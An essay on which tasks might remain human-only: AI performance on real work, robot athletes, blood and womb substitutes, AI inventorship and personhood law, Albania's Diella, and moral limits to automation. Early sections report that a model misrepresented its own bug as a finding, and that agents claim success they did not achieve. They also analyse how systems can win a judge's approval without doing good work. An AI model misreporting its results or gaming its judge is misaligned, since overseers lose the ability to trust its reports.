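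Epoch tested six newer models in November, and none met the employee standard on any task (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The models also preferred their own output to better human work. A model that cannot recognise better work gains much less from making ten drafts and choosing one than a writer or designer with good taste does.

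Some of the failures were mistakes regardless of what readers thought of the result. In one October task, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' output too low, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these missing answers as an important finding about the models. Taste mattered more when Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart where Epoch's own designer had made a clean, simple one, since a chart is good if its readers can understand it.

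The evidence suggests that machines can learn human standards from examples or feedback, which would mean the gap is not permanent. Hong and colleagues dropped a simple chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Chakrabarty and colleagues reversed the preferences of trained writers by fine-tuning a model, at a median cost of $81 per author. Fable 5.2's lead over its predecessor also suggests rapid progress, if the two rounds of Epoch's test were equally hard.

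Progress has been uneven, though. GPT-6.2 Astra scored no higher in November than GPT-6 Astra had in October. On the Remote Labor Index, which tests whether AI can complete real freelance projects to a professional standard, the best agent scored 2.5 percent in late 2025. The top score was still below 5 percent in mid-2026, before the latest models came out, according to HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) thinks that AI is still well behind people at parts of many tasks, and that the gaps are harder to describe now that they are no longer simple errors. Developers may therefore find it hard to write instructions that correct them. But the fine-tuned models learned the authors' styles from their books, without anyone describing what makes the prose good.

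### Pleasing the judge without doing the work well

A sceptic could reply that a system trained on people's approval may learn to win these comparisons without doing good work.

When people's judgments are used to measure something else, such as accuracy, work can look good enough to deliver and still be wrong. Fortune (2026) reported that the consulting firm Deloitte had produced two reports full of fabrications for government clients in Australia and Canada. Measuring the result separately helps catch such failures. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether AI agents could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The agents' best efforts achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement. The article's subtitle warns that AI will claim to have succeeded, but such a claim does not change the measured improvement.

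The problem also has a simple mathematical form. Suppose that a judge's rating r is the sum of the work's true quality q and an error e:

r = q + e

Suppose also that q and e are independent and normally distributed, with variances σ_q² and σ_e², and that all three quantities are measured from their averages. For a work with rating r, the expected error is then

E(e | r) = r · σ_e² / (σ_q² + σ_e²)

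If the two variances are equal, then on average five points of a rating ten points above average come from error. The expected error grows with the rating, so a system that produces thousands of versions and submits the highest-rated one will tend to pick one that the judge overrates. A system that learns the judge's particular weaknesses can inflate its ratings even more. People exploit such weaknesses too, and Richards's students were taken in by Noyes's bombast.

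If the standard is the judges' immediate reaction, then by definition that reaction can't be mistaken. A comedian who makes the whole room laugh, for example, hasn't tricked anyone into thinking the jokes were funny. The objection works only if some other reaction matters more than the one measured, such as what readers think of a poem after a month, or what Hume's critics think of it. Porter and Machery suggest that the human poems reward close study in a way that ChatGPT's may not. If so, readers who spent a month with both might change their minds.

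The objection can also mean that the judges rated only part of the task. In *Empathy AI in healthcare* (2025), the reply that scored highest for compassion was Claude's answer to how a healthcare worker should approach a patient frustrated by a long wait in an emergency department. It offered to fetch a blanket and promised to keep the patient updated personally. The reply would score the same whether or not anyone brought the blanket, so a high score for writing a compassionate message is weak evidence about how well the patient would be looked after.

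In each case the remedy is a better criterion. One could ask readers again after a month, use more experienced critics or check whether the patient got the blanket. A machine might do much worse by these criteria, but they are still based on the output.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) describes interviews with trained writers who learned that they had preferred AI-written passages. Many then said that the value of writing lies in the process and intention behind it, rather than in the quality of the text. They may be right about why writing matters, but this criterion depends on who does the writing, so it changes the task from writing something that people like to writing it as a human.

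## Tasks that need a human body

People use their bodies to carry a sofa upstairs, give a pint of blood and run a marathon, but the body plays a different role in each. A mover's body is only a means of getting the sofa upstairs, and a robot that did this without damaging the sofa would have done the job just as well. The same is true of surgery, where the patient cares about the outcome. A blood donor gives the patient part of their own body. A runner needs a human body to be allowed into a human marathon.

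### Robots against human records

In 2026, humanoid robots ran faster than the best humans over at least three distances.

| Distance | Robot | Human record |
|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 8.64 seconds | 9.58 seconds |
| 400 metres | 38.15 seconds | 43.03 seconds |
| Half-marathon (21.0975 km) | 50 min 26 s | 57 min 20 s |

The sprint times come from the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August, as reported in Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s* (2026) and People's Daily Online's *Robot "Tiangong" breaks men's 400m world record* (2026). A year earlier, the best robot took over 12 seconds to run the 100 metres. The half-marathon time comes from a race in Beijing in April. The winning robot in 2025 took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds, according to PBS NewsHour's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026).

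The robots raced under different conditions from human runners. Beijing Municipal Government's *Who is Winner?* (2026) says that the half-marathon robots started 30 seconds apart, and that a judge followed each one in a golf cart to record battery swaps, rule violations and penalty times. In the 100-metre final, the robots collapsed one by one after the finish, and helpers carried some away on stretchers, according to Xinhua's *Programmed to win, built to push the limits* (2026). The falls don't affect their times, but a robot that falls after 100 metres would be poorly suited to delivery work.

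Machines are not yet the best at every sport. According to Gizmodo's *Watch Sony's AI Robot Compete With and Beat Elite Table Tennis Players*, Sony's table-tennis robot, Ace, won three of five matches against elite players in April 2025 but lost both its matches against professionals. Between February and April 2026 it beat seven of eight professionals at least once, according to Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026). Four of the eight played it in front of external umpires. Of these four, Ace won every match against Miyuu Kihara, then 26th in the women's world rankings, and the Olympic medallist Miu Hirano, but only half its matches against one of the men and a third against the other.

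Hirano thought Ace could rank in the top ten among women but only around 50th among men, since men with better serves or more power could break through its defence. Ace also can't yet produce as much spin as professionals. All its opponents were facing it for the first time, so they might do better once they learned how it plays.

The table tennis robot Ace uses nine cameras around the court, as Fortune's *Meet Ace, the paddle-wielding robot who just beat humans at ping pong* (2026) points out. The cameras don't count against Ace if the task is to win points under the official rules, but Ace has never tried to do so with only two eyes in its head, as human players do.

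### Running faster without winning the race

Jones (2026), in *Robot runners beat humans in Beijing half-marathon*, reports that robots and people ran the same course that day, but barriers separated their tracks. They were in separate races, so the robot that finished in 50:26 did not win the human half-marathon, and a person who finished in 49 minutes could not have won the robots' race.

Covering 21 kilometres as fast as possible is an output-based task, and motorcycles have been better at it than people for over a century. Winning a human race is a performer-based task, because only humans can enter. People may have good reasons to keep robots out of such races, but a robot's exclusion isn't evidence of how fast it can run.

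The robots' race was performer-based too. The first robot to finish took 48:19, but a person was steering it by remote control, and the organisers multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2. That raised its time to about 57:59, so the title went to a robot that had navigated by itself.

Organisers could let robots into a human race by changing a rule, although it would then no longer be a human race. But a robot could not give blood whatever rules a blood bank adopted, because it has no blood.

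### Giving blood or keeping the patient alive

Whether blood donation is a human-only task depends on its goal. If the goal is to supply blood from a human body, only someone with a human body can do it. If the goal is to keep a bleeding patient alive, anything that carries enough oxygen to the tissues might work. A robot surgeon that caused less bleeding would also help.

Blood substitutes are still poor. Many consist of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells, without the cells around it. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain why this is dangerous in *Hemoglobin-based oxygen carriers*. Free haemoglobin removes nitric oxide, which normally keeps blood vessels relaxed, so they narrow and blood pressure rises. It also oxidises and produces molecules that damage tissue. In a trial of one early product, 24 of the 52 patients given it died within 28 days, compared with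 8 of the 46 given saline. A 2008 analysis of 16 trials covering five products found a 30 percent higher risk of death and 2.7 times the risk of a heart attack.

The US Food and Drug Administration has never fully approved such a product for human use. One made from cow haemoglobin has limited approval in South Africa and Russia. Tang and colleagues consider a universal substitute a distant goal. They propose a more modest one, an "oxygen bridge" that keeps tissues alive for a while when a transfusion is unavailable or isn't enough. A substitute could do this without being as good as blood.

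Another approach is to grow real red blood cells outside the body. In a British trial called RESTORE, researchers grew red cells from stem cells in volunteers' blood and gave small doses to other people. They gave the last dose by February 2026 and expect results in late 2026 or early 2027, according to NIHR BioResource's *Final batch of red blood cells produced in RESTORE* (2026). If a permanent cell line could replace the volunteers' stem cells, the process would need a human donor only once. For now, the aim is to make very rare blood types. Cambridge University Hospitals' *Lab-grown blood given to people in world-first clinical trial* says that most transfusions will always rely on donors, though that is a bold forecast.

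This kind of redescription can go too far. If "win the human marathon" becomes "give the crowd an exciting afternoon", a fireworks display might count as success. A reasonable test is whether the people who want the task done would accept the substitute. Marathon organisers would not accept fireworks in place of a race, but most patients who are losing blood want to live, and would accept an artificial product if it were as safe as blood.

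### Carrying a pregnancy

For pregnancy, the result of the same test depends on the person. An artificial womb could satisfy people who want a healthy baby and would happily skip the pregnancy, but not those who want to carry the child themselves.

Artificial wombs cannot yet replace pregnancy. *Artificial Womb Technology* (Bashier, Balhamar and colleagues, 2026) covers 22 studies in which researchers kept animal fetuses alive in these devices for at least a day. The longest run was 28 days, about a fifth of a sheep's pregnancy, with a lamb in a fluid-filled bag. The lamb's own heart pumped its blood through an oxygenator. Most systems that used a mechanical pump lasted a week at most. Clotting, bleeding and infection remain problems, and nobody has run a human trial.

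Researchers designed artificial placentas to help very premature babies, not to replace pregnancy. An Australian team testing one in sheep hopes to give babies another three or four weeks of development, and its leader thinks clinical use is at least 10 to 15 years away, according to Xinhua's *Researchers working on artificial placentas for premature babies* (2026). Other scientists have studied the beginning of pregnancy, when embryos implant, using human embryos and womb lining made in the laboratory. They told Michigan Public (2025) that growing a baby entirely outside the body remains a theoretical possibility. Carrying a human pregnancy to term still requires a human body, but only because no technology yet exists for the months in between.

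### Simulated research participants

People who volunteer for a drug trial also provide their bodies for testing, so that researchers can learn what the drug does to people. A good enough simulation could show this without anyone taking the drug, but it is hard to know whether a simulation is good enough, because it is wrong wherever it differs from what happens in human bodies.

Blood substitutes are meant to reduce the need for human blood, but they still have to be tested in people. Tang and colleagues recommend testing new ones in the laboratory, then on models such as heart tissue grown from human cells, and then on animals before any human study. These steps make the human trial safer but don't replace it. For example, Japanese researchers have tried to make haemoglobin safer by enclosing it in tiny artificial capsules. To test the capsules, they planned to give 16 healthy adults infusions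 of up to 400 millilitres, according to the Japanese trial registry's entry, jRCT's *Phase Ib study of NMU-HbV as a red blood cell substitute* (2025).

Psychology looks easier to simulate, because the data are often answers to questions, which a language model can also give. In a 2025 study by Ziyan Cui, Ning Li and Huaikang Zhou, three language models repeated 156 experiments from psychology and management and reproduced roughly three quarters of the main effects. But where the original study had found no effect, the models usually found one, and their effects tended to be too large. They may also have seen some of the published results in training. Much better models exist now, but a researcher who doesn't know whether an effect is real would need evidence that these models produce fewer false positives.

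Models do worse at predicting individuals, as the digital twins described earlier did, but even a model that is good at typical answers can be a poor replacement for a survey. With σ for the spread of people's ratings and b for the model's error, as before, the average of a random sample of n people has an expected squared error of σ²/n, which equals the model's b² when

n = σ²/b²

If σ is two points and b is one, n is 4, so asking five randomly chosen people would give a better estimate than the model would. To match a survey of 400 people, the model's error could be at most a tenth of a point.

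### Whether understanding needs a human body

Some philosophers think human understanding depends on having a human body. If so, machines might also fail at tasks that don't obviously involve the body, such as interpreting a poem or giving advice.

Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known case for the body's role in understanding in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. He argued that people don't make sense of the world by consulting a list of facts and rules. To know what a chair is, for example, a person has to know how human bodies bend and that they get tired. A programmer who tried to write all this down would also need rules for when each fact matters, then rules for applying those rules, and so on. In a 2007 essay, Dreyfus said that a machine that found things significant as we do would need a model of a body very like ours, with our needs, pleasures and pains. The linguist George Lakoff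 and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued that people also understand many abstract ideas through bodily experience. We say that prices rise, for instance, because a pile gets higher as we add to it.

Dreyfus's regress is a strong argument against programs built from explicit rules, which most AI researchers were writing in 1972. It is weaker against systems that learn from examples, since nobody has to write the rules. His argument also doesn't show that the body has to be human. A robot can run low on power or damage a joint, and might learn from its own experience what matters to it. People born without the use of their limbs understand chairs and rising prices perfectly well. Dreyfus could answer that they still share human needs and a human upbringing, but that would mean the shape of the body matters less than he suggested.

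The missing understanding can affect a machine's score on an output-based test only if it changes the machine's answers, and tests should be able to detect such a difference. So far, judges in Turing's game have had little success exposing machines by asking about human experience. This makes it harder to argue that machines will do worse without a body, though it does not prove that they understand such experience.

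### Brain emulations and bodies run by software

Two imaginary cases make it less clear what counts as a non-human agent. The first is a brain emulation, a program that copies a particular woman's brain so closely that it thinks as she does and has her memories. It could not donate blood, but it would remember falling off a bicycle, so French's questions about bodily experience would not distinguish it from a human.

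An emulation of a human brain is arguably human if being human means having a human mind. If it means belonging to a biological species, the emulation is a non-human agent with human understanding but no human body. Counting the emulation as human also raises the standard that other machines have to meet. For example, an emulation that ran a thousand times faster than a brain could set human records in mental arithmetic that no biological human could approach.

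The other case is a human body grown in a laboratory, with no working brain, that software controls through implants. Such a body could give blood and perhaps carry a pregnancy. Growing one is far beyond today's artificial wombs, but in 2025 three Stanford researchers, Carsten Charlesworth, Henry Greely and Hiromitsu Nakauchi, proposed growing human bodies that could not think or feel pain, to supply organs and test drugs.

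Whether a non-human agent would be doing these things depends on whether the agent is the software or the whole organism. We usually identify agents by what makes their decisions. For example, someone who receives a donated heart is still the same person. By that standard, the agent is the software, which isn't human, so giving blood requires a human body but not a human agent. Someone who counts the whole organism as the agent could call it human because of its cells, but would then have to accept that a human can be run entirely by software.

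The organisers of a human marathon would also have to decide whether their race is for human bodies or for human runners, because the body would pass any blood or DNA test.

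## Tasks that need legal or institutional standing

Some tasks exist only because of rules, and often the same rules decide who can perform them. People could run 42 kilometres even if nobody had ever organised a marathon, but they couldn't convict a defendant without laws and courts, however carefully they weighed the evidence.

### How a rule can create a task

The British philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) that people often use words to do something rather than to describe it. Someone who says "I do" at their own wedding is getting married, not reporting a marriage. Austin called such utterances performative. They aren't true or false, but they can go wrong. If the wrong person speaks, the act misfires and has no effect. Austin imagined a passer-by who smashes the bottle against a new ship and names it the *Mr. Stalin*. The ship doesn't get that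 name, because nobody appointed him to name it. But a man who says "I promise" without meaning it has still made a promise.

The same is true of an oath of office. When Albania's current cabinet took office in 2025, the ministers swore on their honour to implement the constitution faithfully, according to the Albanian Government. A minister who was lying would still be a minister. Reciting the oath sincerely would not make a bystander a minister, so even if a machine could mean what it said, that would not be enough for its oath to work.

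The American philosopher John Searle explained this kind of status as the result of rules that people accept. Traffic rules regulate driving, which people could do without them, but the rules of chess make checkmate possible. Searle gave rules like those of chess the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, a jury's announcement of "guilty" counts as a conviction in a criminal trial. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), he imagined a tribe whose boundary wall crumbles until only a line of stones is left. The wall's height kept people out, but the stones do so only while people accept them as a boundary.

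Machines can perform some tasks that rules create. Chess programs checkmate people all the time, because X in that rule is a position on the board, whoever brought it about. In the rule about convictions, X includes the status of the people who announce the verdict. Tasks like this fit a simple formula:

s(o, A) = q(o) · e(A)

Here q(o) is the quality of the output, and e(A) is 1 if performer A is eligible and 0 if not. Suppose a machine's verdicts have a quality of 9 out of 10 and a juror's have a quality of 6. While only the juror is eligible, the machine scores 0 and the juror scores 6. If lawmakers make the machine eligible, it scores 9, although neither the machine nor its verdicts have changed. Its earlier score of 0 therefore didn't measure how well it weighs evidence. If the task is only to reach a verdict with legal effect, the formula no longer includes quality, and a foolish verdict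 from an eligible jury scores as well as a wise one.

### What eligibility rules test

Some eligibility rules require ability as well as status. The table separates the two requirements and is based on the US Constitution and federal statutes, Delaware's company law and Article 45 of the *Constitution of Albania*. The rows on inventors and authors also draw on court rulings.

| Role | Ability required | Status required |
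|---|---|---|
| Juror in a US federal court | Speaking English, and reading and writing it well enough to complete a form; being fit to serve | US citizen, at least 18, a year's residence in the district, no disqualifying criminal record or charge |
| Voter in Albania | None, unless a court has declared the person mentally incompetent | Citizen, at least 18 |
| Member of the US House of Representatives | None | At least 25, US citizen for seven years, lives in the state |
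| Inventor on a US patent | Having devised the invention | Human |
| Author under US copyright law | Having created an original work | Human |
| Director of a Delaware corporation | None | Human |

Voters, members of Congress and company directors do not have to show any skill. Voting is an extreme case, because nobody grades a vote as right or wrong. Someone who has studied every manifesto gets one vote, the same as someone who picks a name at random. A machine that predicted the effects of policies better than any economist could not vote in Albania, and if it could, its vote would count no more than anyone else's.

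Lawmakers have often changed who is legally allowed to do a task. In early 1957, Alabama, Mississippi and South Carolina still kept women off juries, and federal courts followed each state's rules on who could serve. The Civil Rights Act of 1957 opened federal juries to women in every state, though their ability to weigh evidence had not changed.

### Machines as inventors and authors

The American computer scientist Stephen Thaler has spent years trying to get courts to recognise his AI systems as inventors and authors. He insisted that they had done the work themselves, so the courts could rule on the systems' legal status without working out how much a person had contributed.

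Thaler applied for patents on a food container and a flashing emergency light and named his system DABUS as the inventor. The US patent office refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Vidal* in August 2022. Alston & Bird's *Patent Case Summaries* (2022) explains that the Patent Act refers to inventors as "individuals", which ordinarily means human beings. The court also relied on an earlier ruling that corporations and sovereigns cannot be inventors (Holland & Knight, 2022).

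Thaler cited a provision that the way an invention is made should not count against it. Judge Leonard Stark replied that this provision concerns how an invention comes about and does not override the rule on "who may be an inventor", according to Fed Circuit Blog (2022). The court ruled only on whether an AI can legally be an inventor, not on whether it is able to invent. Jones Day's *Federal Circuit Affirms Patent Inventors Must Be Human Not AI* (2022) notes that the court didn't need to inquire into the nature of invention.

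The UK Supreme Court unanimously reached the same result in December 2023, under the Patents Act 1977. It stressed that it was interpreting the act, not deciding whether inventions by AI should be patentable. It added that the case might well have gone differently if Thaler had claimed that he was the inventor and had used DABUS as a sophisticated tool.

DABUS has fared differently elsewhere. In 2021, South Africa granted a patent that named DABUS as the inventor, but the country's patent office did not examine whether inventions were new, so the grant is poor evidence that DABUS is inventive. In Australia, a judge ruled in July 2021 that an AI system could be an inventor, and a higher court reversed the ruling in April 2022. DABUS's legal standing there changed twice without any change in its ability to invent.

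Thaler named another of his systems, the Creativity Machine, as the author of a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, and the US Copyright Office refused to register the picture. Millett (2025), in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, upheld the refusal for the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Her reasons had nothing to do with the picture's quality. She concluded that the Copyright Act makes humanity "a necessary condition for authorship", as IPWatchdog's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Human Authorship Requirement in Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) reports. One of her reasons was that the act assumes authors have lifespans, heirs and nationalities. For example, copyright usually lasts for 70 years after the author's death.

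The US Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on March 2, 2026, without giving reasons, according to Bomboy (2026) in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*. That left the ruling in place without endorsing it. Morgan Lewis explains in *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) that the justices could still take up the question in a later case. But Knobbe Martens, in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, expects that any change will now probably have to come from Congress.

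Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* predicts that the ruling will have little practical effect, because the person who made or used the AI can claim authorship. Thaler gave up that argument by naming the machine as the author. The courts have not settled how much a person has to contribute to qualify as the author. Still, two identical pictures can now have different legal protection if a person did much of the work on one and none on the other.

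### Companies as a precedent

Companies have legal standing without being human. They can own property, sign contracts and sue. Lawmakers granted these powers because they were useful, without requiring proof that a company could think.

But lawmakers grant each of these powers separately. Companies cannot serve on juries or be inventors. US copyright law does treat an employer as the author of what its staff produce at work, which is why Millett required a human author only "in the first instance". In the United Kingdom, companies have long been able to serve as directors of other companies, provided at least one director is human. Delaware requires all directors to be human, and neither rule depends on a director's business ability.

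Companies cannot vote in most public elections, and an exception in Newark, Delaware, shows why lawmakers might be wary of letting machines vote. The city let companies that owned property vote in a 2018 referendum, and one property manager voted 31 times, on behalf of 31 companies. The city later changed its rules. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) raises a similar worry that a developer could copy an AI system to create a vast number of digital voters. This is a good reason not to give every copy a vote, even if each one has sensible political judgment.

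The precedent is limited, though, because companies act through people. Human managers decide whether a company sues, and human lawyers argue the case. Companies therefore show that the law can give standing to something that isn't human, but they are not an example of a nonhuman that makes its own decisions.

Software could make the decisions for a company that has legal standing. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that some US statutes already let someone set up a limited liability company, bind it by contract to follow a program's decisions, and then leave it with no human members. No court has settled whether this would work.

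An entity can have legal standing without being able to make decisions. Jaynes (2019), in *Legal personhood for artificial intelligence*, lists the conditions that the legal scholar Christopher Stone proposed in 1972 for holding legal rights. A public body must be willing to review actions that may violate the right. The holder must be able to bring legal action, the court must take injury to it into account, and any remedy must benefit it. Stone argued that natural objects such as trees could meet these conditions if people went to court on their behalf. In 2017, New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, with human guardians to act for it.

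### State laws against AI personhood

In 2022, Idaho passed a law denying legal personhood to AI, animals, environmental features and inanimate objects. North Dakota followed in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in 2026. According to Wired (2026), lawmakers have introduced 23 bills on the rights of AI systems since 2022.

Tennessee's bill excludes AI from the legal definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person", according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). It passed the state senate by 26 votes to 6 and the house by 93 to 2. Oklahoma's lower house passed its own bill by 94 to 2 in March, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), but by September only the first four states had enacted such laws.

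Bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin would also bar AI from marrying. AI Frontiers points out that no jurisdiction lets anyone marry an AI, and that AI systems have no legal rights to lose. The enacted laws mainly stop judges from recognising AI personhood in future.

Thaddeus Claggett, who sponsored the Ohio bill, told reporters that a donkey's ability to speak would not make it human. By that reasoning, no improvement in ability could make a machine eligible to marry. Landymore's *Ohio Seeks to Ban Human-AI Marriage* also quotes him as wanting prohibitions in place as computers get better at acting like humans, so he treats improvement as a reason for the ban.

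The Missouri bill, published by the Missouri House of Representatives, also declares AI systems to be "nonsentient". Lawmakers can decide that no union with a machine counts as a marriage, because marriage is a status that exists because of rules, but they can't decide whether a machine feels anything. At most, a statute can require courts to treat a machine as if it feels nothing.

Laws on professional titles leave more room for machines to do the work. According to AI Law Wiki, another Tennessee law forbids AI to represent itself as a mental health professional. A chatbot that claimed to be a psychologist would break this law even if its advice were excellent. Illinois went further in 2025 and barred AI from conducting therapy at all, a ban that would apply even to a chatbot that got better results than human therapists.

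### Albania's AI "minister"

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would join his cabinet and make public tenders free of corruption. Diella had started as an assistant on the government's website. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that Diella has no signature and that the decree appointing the cabinet did not list it as a minister. The president's decrees instead made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella.

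Even Diella's speech to parliament depended on Rama's standing. He played it during his own speaking time, according to Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*. *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament* (Semini, 2025) reports that an avatar in traditional dress argued that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood". The avatar asked lawmakers to judge it by its function rather than its origin.

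Thirty-nine opposition lawmakers asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the relevant parts of the decrees, arguing that the president had created a new ministerial structure with no basis in the constitution. A majority of the court rejected their request on October 8, 2026, while two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the court's full reasons, which appeared a month later. The court reasoned that the rules on who can be a minister do not apply to Diella because it is a program, not a natural person with legal capacity. It described Diella as a tool for processing data on public tenders.

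The decrees therefore remain in force. The opposition lost partly because Diella isn't a minister, so the court had no appointment to review. If Rama meant his announcement as an appointment, it misfired, in Austin's terms.

The court also held that using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers, according to Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për 'ministren virtuale' Diella* (2026). If Diella recommended a bidder, an official with the power to award the contract would still have to sign it. Euronews Albania's *Rama Clarifies the Role of Virtual Minister Diella* reports Rama as saying that Diella makes no decisions and that "we decide for her". Responsibility for harm also falls on people and organisations. A woman named Bisha sued Rama, the cabinet, the state's IT agency and a private company over the use of her face and voice for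 the avatar, according to DW.

There is little evidence that Diella could do a minister's job. An IT specialist told DW in 2025 that it was "just a chatbot". But the court did not test Diella's ability, and the court's reasoning would apply equally to a program that ran tenders better than any minister.

### Whether these tasks mark a limit of machines

As long as US law reserves federal jury service for citizens, no machine can match or outperform people at every task on a list that includes jury service. This limit is real, but it is a poor measure of what machines can do. By the same measure, a law requiring a certified program to approve railway timetables would make people worse than machines at that task, even those who had done it well the day before.

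A defender of the human advantage could reply that changing the rule sometimes changes the task, as letting robots into a human marathon would. Whether it does depends on what people want from the role. A company that wants to protect a new drug would probably accept a patent that named a machine as inventor, but a defendant who wants a trial by fellow citizens may not accept a machine as a juror, even if a new law allows it. There may also be moral reasons for a rule that keeps the decision with people, but the reasons for such a rule need not include a machine's lack of skill.

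Lawmakers could also make standing depend on ability. In *Do Androids Dream?* (2011), Hubbard imagines a university computer system that announces it is a person and refuses to be property. He separates its claim to have a person's capacities from its claim to the right to own itself. Hubbard argues that the law should grant this right to any machine that can think and communicate in complex ways, has a sense of itself and its own plan for life, and can live in a community with others, unless there is a very good reason not to. Under present law, the university could still own the computer even if it met all of these criteria. Hubbard treats voting and other political rights as a further question.

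## Decisions that people think a human ought to make

Even if a machine judged cases better than any jury and the law allowed it to serve, some people would still want human jurors because they think it is wrong for a machine to judge a person. The economist Daniel Susskind calls objections like this "moral limits" to automation. His examples include pulling the trigger of a weapon, passing a serious sentence and making a life-or-death medical decision. In each case people think a human ought to decide, which is different from merely preferring a human, though Susskind admits the two can be hard to tell apart in practice.

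He contrasts valuing an outcome with valuing a process. People who care only about the outcome of a trial want the court to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, so they have no reason to object to a machine that does this better. People who value the process also care who decides. Some arguments for human decisions are actually about outcomes, such as the argument that a human should decide because humans can explain their reasons. But doctors who have to justify a diagnosis often appeal to intuition, and machines may one day give better explanations than they do.

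A moral objection to machine judges, like the legal rules on jurors, lowers a machine's score only if the task is defined as having a fellow human pass sentence.

### What people would refuse to automate

In a 2025 working paper, *Performance or Principle*, Simon Friis and James Riley tried to separate doubts about AI's performance from objections of principle. They surveyed 2,357 US adults about 940 occupations, with each person rating ten. Participants first said whether AI should take over a job's core tasks given what it can do now, and then whether it should if it could do them better than people and much more cheaply. The share of occupations in which most people supported automation rose from 30 to 58 percent, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. For many jobs, then, people objected to AI's performance rather than to automation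 on principle.

The participants also answered seven questions about whether using AI in the job would be wrong however well it performed. One asked whether they would feel betrayed if they found out that AI was being used. Friis and Riley averaged the answers into a score from 1 to 7, and counted AI as morally repugnant in an occupation if the 95 percent confidence interval for the occupation's mean score was entirely above the midpoint of 4 (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026, *Morally Repugnant AI*). About 12 percent of occupations met this test, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists.

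People would not necessarily accept automation in the other 88 percent of occupations. Even when the imagined AI was better and cheaper, about 42 percent of occupations lacked majority support for automation. Each occupation also had only about 25 ratings, so a mean slightly above 4 would not have been enough to place it in the 12 percent. On the other hand, a high mean doesn't show that everyone refused, and it is easy to say "never" to a hypothetical AI.

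Friis and Riley asked about whole occupations, but people may accept AI for some tasks within a job and not for others. When Downes and colleagues asked academics and communications professionals what they used generative AI for, one academic was happy to get the key points for a lecture from it but not the whole lecture, which "wouldn't be my contribution". Similarly, someone might let AI schedule a court's hearings but not convict anyone.

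In June 2025, the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 US adults (New Space Economy, *New Poll*, 2025) about particular uses of AI. Seventy-three percent wanted AI to play no role in advising people about their faith in God, and about two-thirds said the same about judging whether two people could fall in love. According to Axios' *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything* (2025), 60 percent opposed a role for AI in decisions about how to govern the country. But 61 percent accepted at least a small role for it in identifying suspects in a crime.

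These answers may reflect both moral objections and doubts about how well AI works. The same may be true of a YouGov (2026) survey of 1,099 US adult citizens, in which 64 percent had little or no trust in AI to make ethical decisions and 45 percent had little or no trust in it to provide accurate information. Only Friis and Riley asked people to assume that the machine was better.

### Answering for a decision

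Surveys can show that people object to machine decisions, but not whether they are right to. One argument that they are right is about responsibility:

1. Only someone who can answer for a decision should have the power to do serious harm by making it.
2. A machine cannot answer for its decisions, because it feels no guilt and nothing we could do to it would be a punishment.
3. So machines should not make decisions that can do serious harm.

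The main objection is that people can answer for what a machine does, as Albania's prime minister must for Diella. Defenders of the argument reply that if a machine sentenced thousands of people, the minister in charge could answer for choosing it but would know nothing about most of the cases. No person would have decided that a particular man should serve four years rather than two.

The first premise is also harder to defend than it looks. Courts don't punish jurors for honest mistakes, and people in the United States generally cannot sue a judge for damages over a ruling. If answering for a decision means being penalised when it is wrong, jurors and judges generally don't answer for theirs. Answering for a decision could instead mean being morally responsible for it. A juror who learns that she convicted an innocent man can regret it, apologise and explain herself, and today's machines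 cannot do this in the same sense. But the man might reasonably prefer a lower risk of wrongful conviction to a juror who can regret her mistake.

Requiring an official to approve each of the machine's decisions may not close the gap either. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Huq (2020) discusses "automation bias", the tendency to rely on a machine's answer instead of checking it. He knew of no strong evidence of this bias with machine learning at the time. Where it occurs, the official takes the blame for the machine's decision.

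### Judges who could stand trial

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that a judge and a defendant should be able to change places. Their argument has roughly this form:

1. In a democracy, people who judge others must themselves be open to judgment under the same laws.
2. A machine cannot be a defendant.
3. So a machine should not judge people, even if its verdicts are better.

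A juror who could one day be on trial herself may think "there but for the grace of God go I". Brennan-Marquez and Henderson believe that this makes judgment a form of self-rule, and they see it as one of the best reasons to keep criminal juries. But they also say that the legal system will be ready for robot jurors when it has robot defendants, so their argument does not reserve judging for humans forever.

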